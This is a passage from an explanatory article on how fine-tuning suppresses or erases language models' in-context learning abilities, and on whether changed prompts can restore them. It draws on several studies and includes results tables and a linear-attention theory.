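Another possible cause was that training kept pushing the removed pairs towards zero probability and eventually damaged the model's understanding of them. To test this, Luo and colleagues made the training ignore any token that had already become improbable enough. The suppression levelled off, but the internal states deteriorated on the same schedule as before, which supports random movement as the cause.

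Developers can influence that movement. Weight decay, a common training setting, shrinks the weights slightly towards zero at every step, and so away from their pretrained values. Strong enough weight decay made the second stage start earlier. A pull towards the pretrained weights delayed the second stage, and a strong pull prevented it for the whole run. Neither setting changed how soon the model stopped writing the removed pairs. With a pull of this kind, users would still have to change their prompts, but a new prompt might still bring the ability back.

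Recovery gets harder over the period between the two stages, however. When Luo and colleagues retrained the model on the full language, the removed pairs took longer to bring back the later retraining started, even while the internal states were still intact. Fine-tuning had been making those pairs less and less probable, so retraining had more to undo. Recovery by prompting would presumably get harder too, and might stop working some time before the ability is gone.

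### Reading French without writing it

Luo and colleagues repeated the three measurements during the bilingual model's English-only fine-tuning. The model had 34 million weights, and each sentence in its pretraining documents was randomly either English or French.

The model soon began to assign low probability to the first word of a French sentence, even after a French passage. Its ability to predict an English sentence after a French passage, which requires understanding French but not writing it, took longer to decline.

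They tested the model's understanding of French by replacing the French passage with French sentences from unrelated documents. At first, the real passage helped the model predict the English sentence much more than the unrelated sentences did. This advantage almost disappeared once the second stage began, at around step 100. By the end of fine-tuning, the model used French context little better than a model that had never seen French.

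Those 100 steps covered about 3.3 million tokens, a thousandth of the text used in pretraining.

Translating a prompt into French could probably help this model only during the early steps, because after that the model would no longer understand the translated examples. This is an inference, since Luo and colleagues did not test prompt transformations. They do suggest that models whose lost abilities return under other prompts are between the two stages, and they cite Kotha and colleagues' work as an example.

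### Abilities that survive but don't respond to the prompt

An ability can survive fine-tuning and still not return when the prompt changes. Luo and colleagues gave their fine-tuned grammar model the first half of a sequence from the full language, in which about half the pairs were removed ones, and let it write the rest. Before the second stage, the model could usually continue the sequence correctly, but it used kept pairs for nearly all of the continuation.

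The test is harder than most few-shot prompts. In pretraining, the program chose each pair independently, as it did the language of each sentence in the bilingual experiment, so a removed pair early in a sequence was never a sign that more would follow. But in ordinary text, a list that has followed a pattern for three lines usually continues it. A fairer test would pretrain the model on sequences that each stick to one set of pairs, so that the context indicates when to switch.

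Prompt changes also failed with larger models. After fine-tuning on mathematics, Ren and colleagues' Qwen3-4B kept nearly all its exam knowledge, but new labels did not make it answer in the required form. The mT5 model that wrote "True" or "False" within 500 steps did so on prompts with many different layouts, although 500 steps may have been too few for its skills to disappear.

A change of format can help for a while and then stop being enough, as it did in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 on everyday decisions with two possible answers. Each answer reflected one end of a cultural scale, such as individualism versus collectivism, and the training always favoured the same end. Before fine-tuning, the models readily chose the other answer when the prompt told them to follow the opposing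 principle. They did so less and less as training went on, even on topics absent from the training data.

Dierking and colleagues also removed the two options and asked the models to answer in their own words. Some versions that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it this way, but this ability also declined with more training. The prompts contained instructions rather than worked examples, so the experiment provides little evidence about few-shot ability, but the pattern is what one would expect from Luo and colleagues' two stages.

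It is less clear that the later models had lost the ability altogether. Dierking and colleagues asked them which of the two answers expressed a given principle, and they mostly failed on the same questions where they failed to follow instructions. But a model with a fixed habit of choosing the trained answer would fail both tests, since both offered the same options. Fine-tuning on these recognition questions alone restored much of the models' ability to follow the instructions, but this may have either revived a suppressed ability or taught it again.

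### When the prompt is already unfamiliar

Conjugate prompting assumes that fine-tuning does less damage on prompts unlike the fine-tuning data. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, found a case where using very unfamiliar prompts did not prevent the damage. They trained several base models on Basque text and tested them on short lists of numbers or letters. A line might read "12, 40, 31: 40", and after a few such lines the model had to infer that it should copy the largest number.

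These prompts contain no sentences to translate or reword. They are already plain text for the model to continue, so there is no chat template to remove, and they look nothing like Basque prose. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after training.

| Model | Before | After Basque only | After Basque and English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 44.7 | 20.1 | 43.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 49.2 | 29.4 | 47.8 |
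| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.3 | 41.2 | 42.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 51.9 | 43.6 | 50.2 |

Copying a random item from each list would score about 31%. After training on Basque alone, Llama 2 7B scored lower, so it must often have written something that was not on the list. Part of the loss therefore came from failing to pick up even the form of the answer. The larger Llama 2 model also fell below 31%, while Llama 3.1 8B hardly changed.

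The timing was different in the grammar experiment. Llama 2 7B's score fell almost to zero within the first few steps of the Basque training, then slowly recovered part of the way as training continued. If random movement of the weights were the main cause, the score should have fallen late and kept falling.

One difference is that Llama 2 had seen hardly any Basque in pretraining. Luo and colleagues mostly studied data that covered only part of what the model already knew, but in a side experiment they replaced the rules at one level with new ones. The model's internal states quickly stopped distinguishing many of the symbols, then began to distinguish them again as the model learned the new rules. Training a model on something new may therefore disrupt it sooner than training it on part of what it already knows.

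Elhady and colleagues link the damage to how far the weights moved. Llama 2 7B's weights changed more in the first 10 steps of Basque-only training than in the whole run with English mixed in. Including English only in the first tenth of training was enough to keep the final score at 42.9%. This fits Luo and colleagues' finding that holding the weights near their pretrained values protects an ability, though the two groups studied different kinds of ability loss.

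### Examples that no longer affect the question

Fine-tuning could also damage the mechanism a model uses to apply examples to a new question. In Lee and colleagues' theory, this happens to a linear attention model, a single-layer simplification of a transformer that they could solve exactly.

The model predicts a number y from a list of d numbers, x. Here y equals θ · x plus noise, where θ is another list of numbers that defines the task. A prompt contains n example pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), followed by a new x. In pretraining the task keeps changing, so the model has to infer it from the examples.

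Attention in this model depends on two matrices. The query–key matrix determines how strongly each item in the prompt bears on the new x, and the value matrix determines what each item contributes to the answer. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, the solution after ample pretraining amounts to

prediction = [Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)] / (n + 1)

Each example's answer counts for more when its input overlaps with the new one. With no examples, the model always predicts zero.

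Suppose a developer now fine-tunes all the attention weights on one task, θ₀, without examples in the prompts. An optimal solution is

prediction = [θ₀ · x + Σ (θ₀ · xᵢ + yᵢ / w)] / (n + 1)

where w can be any positive number. With no examples this gives θ₀ · x, which is the best possible answer. But the overlap between the examples and the new input has vanished from the formula. Each example now adds an amount that has nothing to do with x, while the model's own answer shrinks. With 20 examples, only a twenty-first of it is left, so examples make the model worse even at the task it was trained on.

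The harm doesn't occur if fine-tuning changes only the value matrix, because the overlap stays in the formula. The next table applies Lee and colleagues' results to their experimental setting, where each input has five numbers. It shows the average squared error, which can't fall below 0.10 because of the noise. "Many examples" means the limit as the number of examples grows, and the opposite task is −θ₀.

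| Training | Trained task, no examples | Trained task, many examples | Opposite task, many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 1.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| All attention weights | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Value matrix only | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Value matrix, also trained with examples | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

When Lee and colleagues trained linear attention models with 20 examples per prompt, the errors on the trained task matched the theory. A model that answered zero every time would have an error of 1.10. Training the value matrix with examples as well removes the remaining avoidable error on the trained task but increases the error on the opposite one.

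### Could any prompt repair the linear model?

Lee and colleagues don't consider changes of prompt, but judging by the formula for the fully fine-tuned model, such changes would probably help little. The new input x appears only in the term θ₀ · x, so different examples in the prompt can raise or lower the prediction by the same amount for every x, but they can't make the model follow another rule.

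For the opposite task, a user could get the right answer by reversing the sign of x in a prompt without examples. But to know that this would work, the user would already have to know how the two tasks were related, and the model would have learned nothing from examples. One version of conjugate prompting reverses the sign of everything in the prompt and then of the answer, but this gives exactly the same prediction as the original prompt.

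In this model, fine-tuning erases the few-shot ability, and no change to the prompt can restore it if the model still has to do the learning. This applies to the end of training. If fine-tuning stops early, some of the overlap remains and the examples still have some effect.

Real language models also have many layers and other components that the theory leaves out. Lee and colleagues' experiments with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct suggest that ordinary fine-tuning does not come close to this result. The table shows the change, in points, in the model's accuracy with seven examples after they fine-tuned different parts of its attention layers on humanities questions without examples. The last column shows the gain in accuracy without examples.

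| Part fine-tuned | Humanities, seven examples | Science and mathematics, seven examples | Humanities, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query, key and value | −4.1 | −5.1 | +5.7 |
| Value only | −2.4 | −0.4 | +6.6 |
| Key only | −1.1 | +2.3 | +2.8 |
| Value only, also trained with examples | −1.8 | −6.5 | +6.0 |

Updating only the value matrix did less harm than updating all three, as the theory predicts, but the model learned slightly more when it should have learned less. Training with examples also helped on the humanities questions and did damage elsewhere. The result for the key matrix fits the theory poorly too, because the key belongs to the part that should stay fixed under the theory. That run may have preserved more simply because the model learned less.

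In another test, the model had to choose which of four ranges contained the number of words in a question. Before fine-tuning and without examples, it scored 26.7%, about chance. With seven examples, it scored 46.6% after fine-tuning all three matrices and 47.8% after fine-tuning the value matrix alone. Lee and colleagues don't report scores without examples for the fine-tuned models. If those stayed near chance, both versions could still learn an unfamiliar task from the prompt, and a better prompt might help either of them.

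### How long is too long?

The number of training steps is a poor guide to whether changing the prompt can still help. The small bilingual model began to lose its understanding of French after about 3.3 million tokens. Llama 3.1 8B kept its score on the number lists after training on Basque for 10,000 steps of about a million tokens each, more than 3,000 times as much text. The models differ in size, and the experiments differ in learning rate, data and the ability tested.

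Luo and colleagues' tests on larger models are also inconclusive. They fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights for 30,000 steps on programs that all used the same indentation or the same way of formatting text, and the two stages appeared in only some cases. They also did not study reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily after the first round of fine-tuning. We therefore can't use their scaling rules to predict when a current chatbot would lose an ability.

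Tests of released models are more informative. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-14B on tasks that require the model to adapt closely to the prompt. On the tasks with free-text answers, the tuned version predicted the answers worse in 117 of 144 comparisons and better in two. Examples in the prompt still brought out the tuned models' general abilities.

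Instruction tuning had evidently not destroyed these models' in-context learning as a whole. They did worse on tasks where the prompt has to override the model's usual behaviour, as the capitals prompt does. We can't tell from the scores whether fine-tuning suppressed that kind of adaptation or erased it. Giving both versions the same tasks in several forms would be a first step towards finding out.
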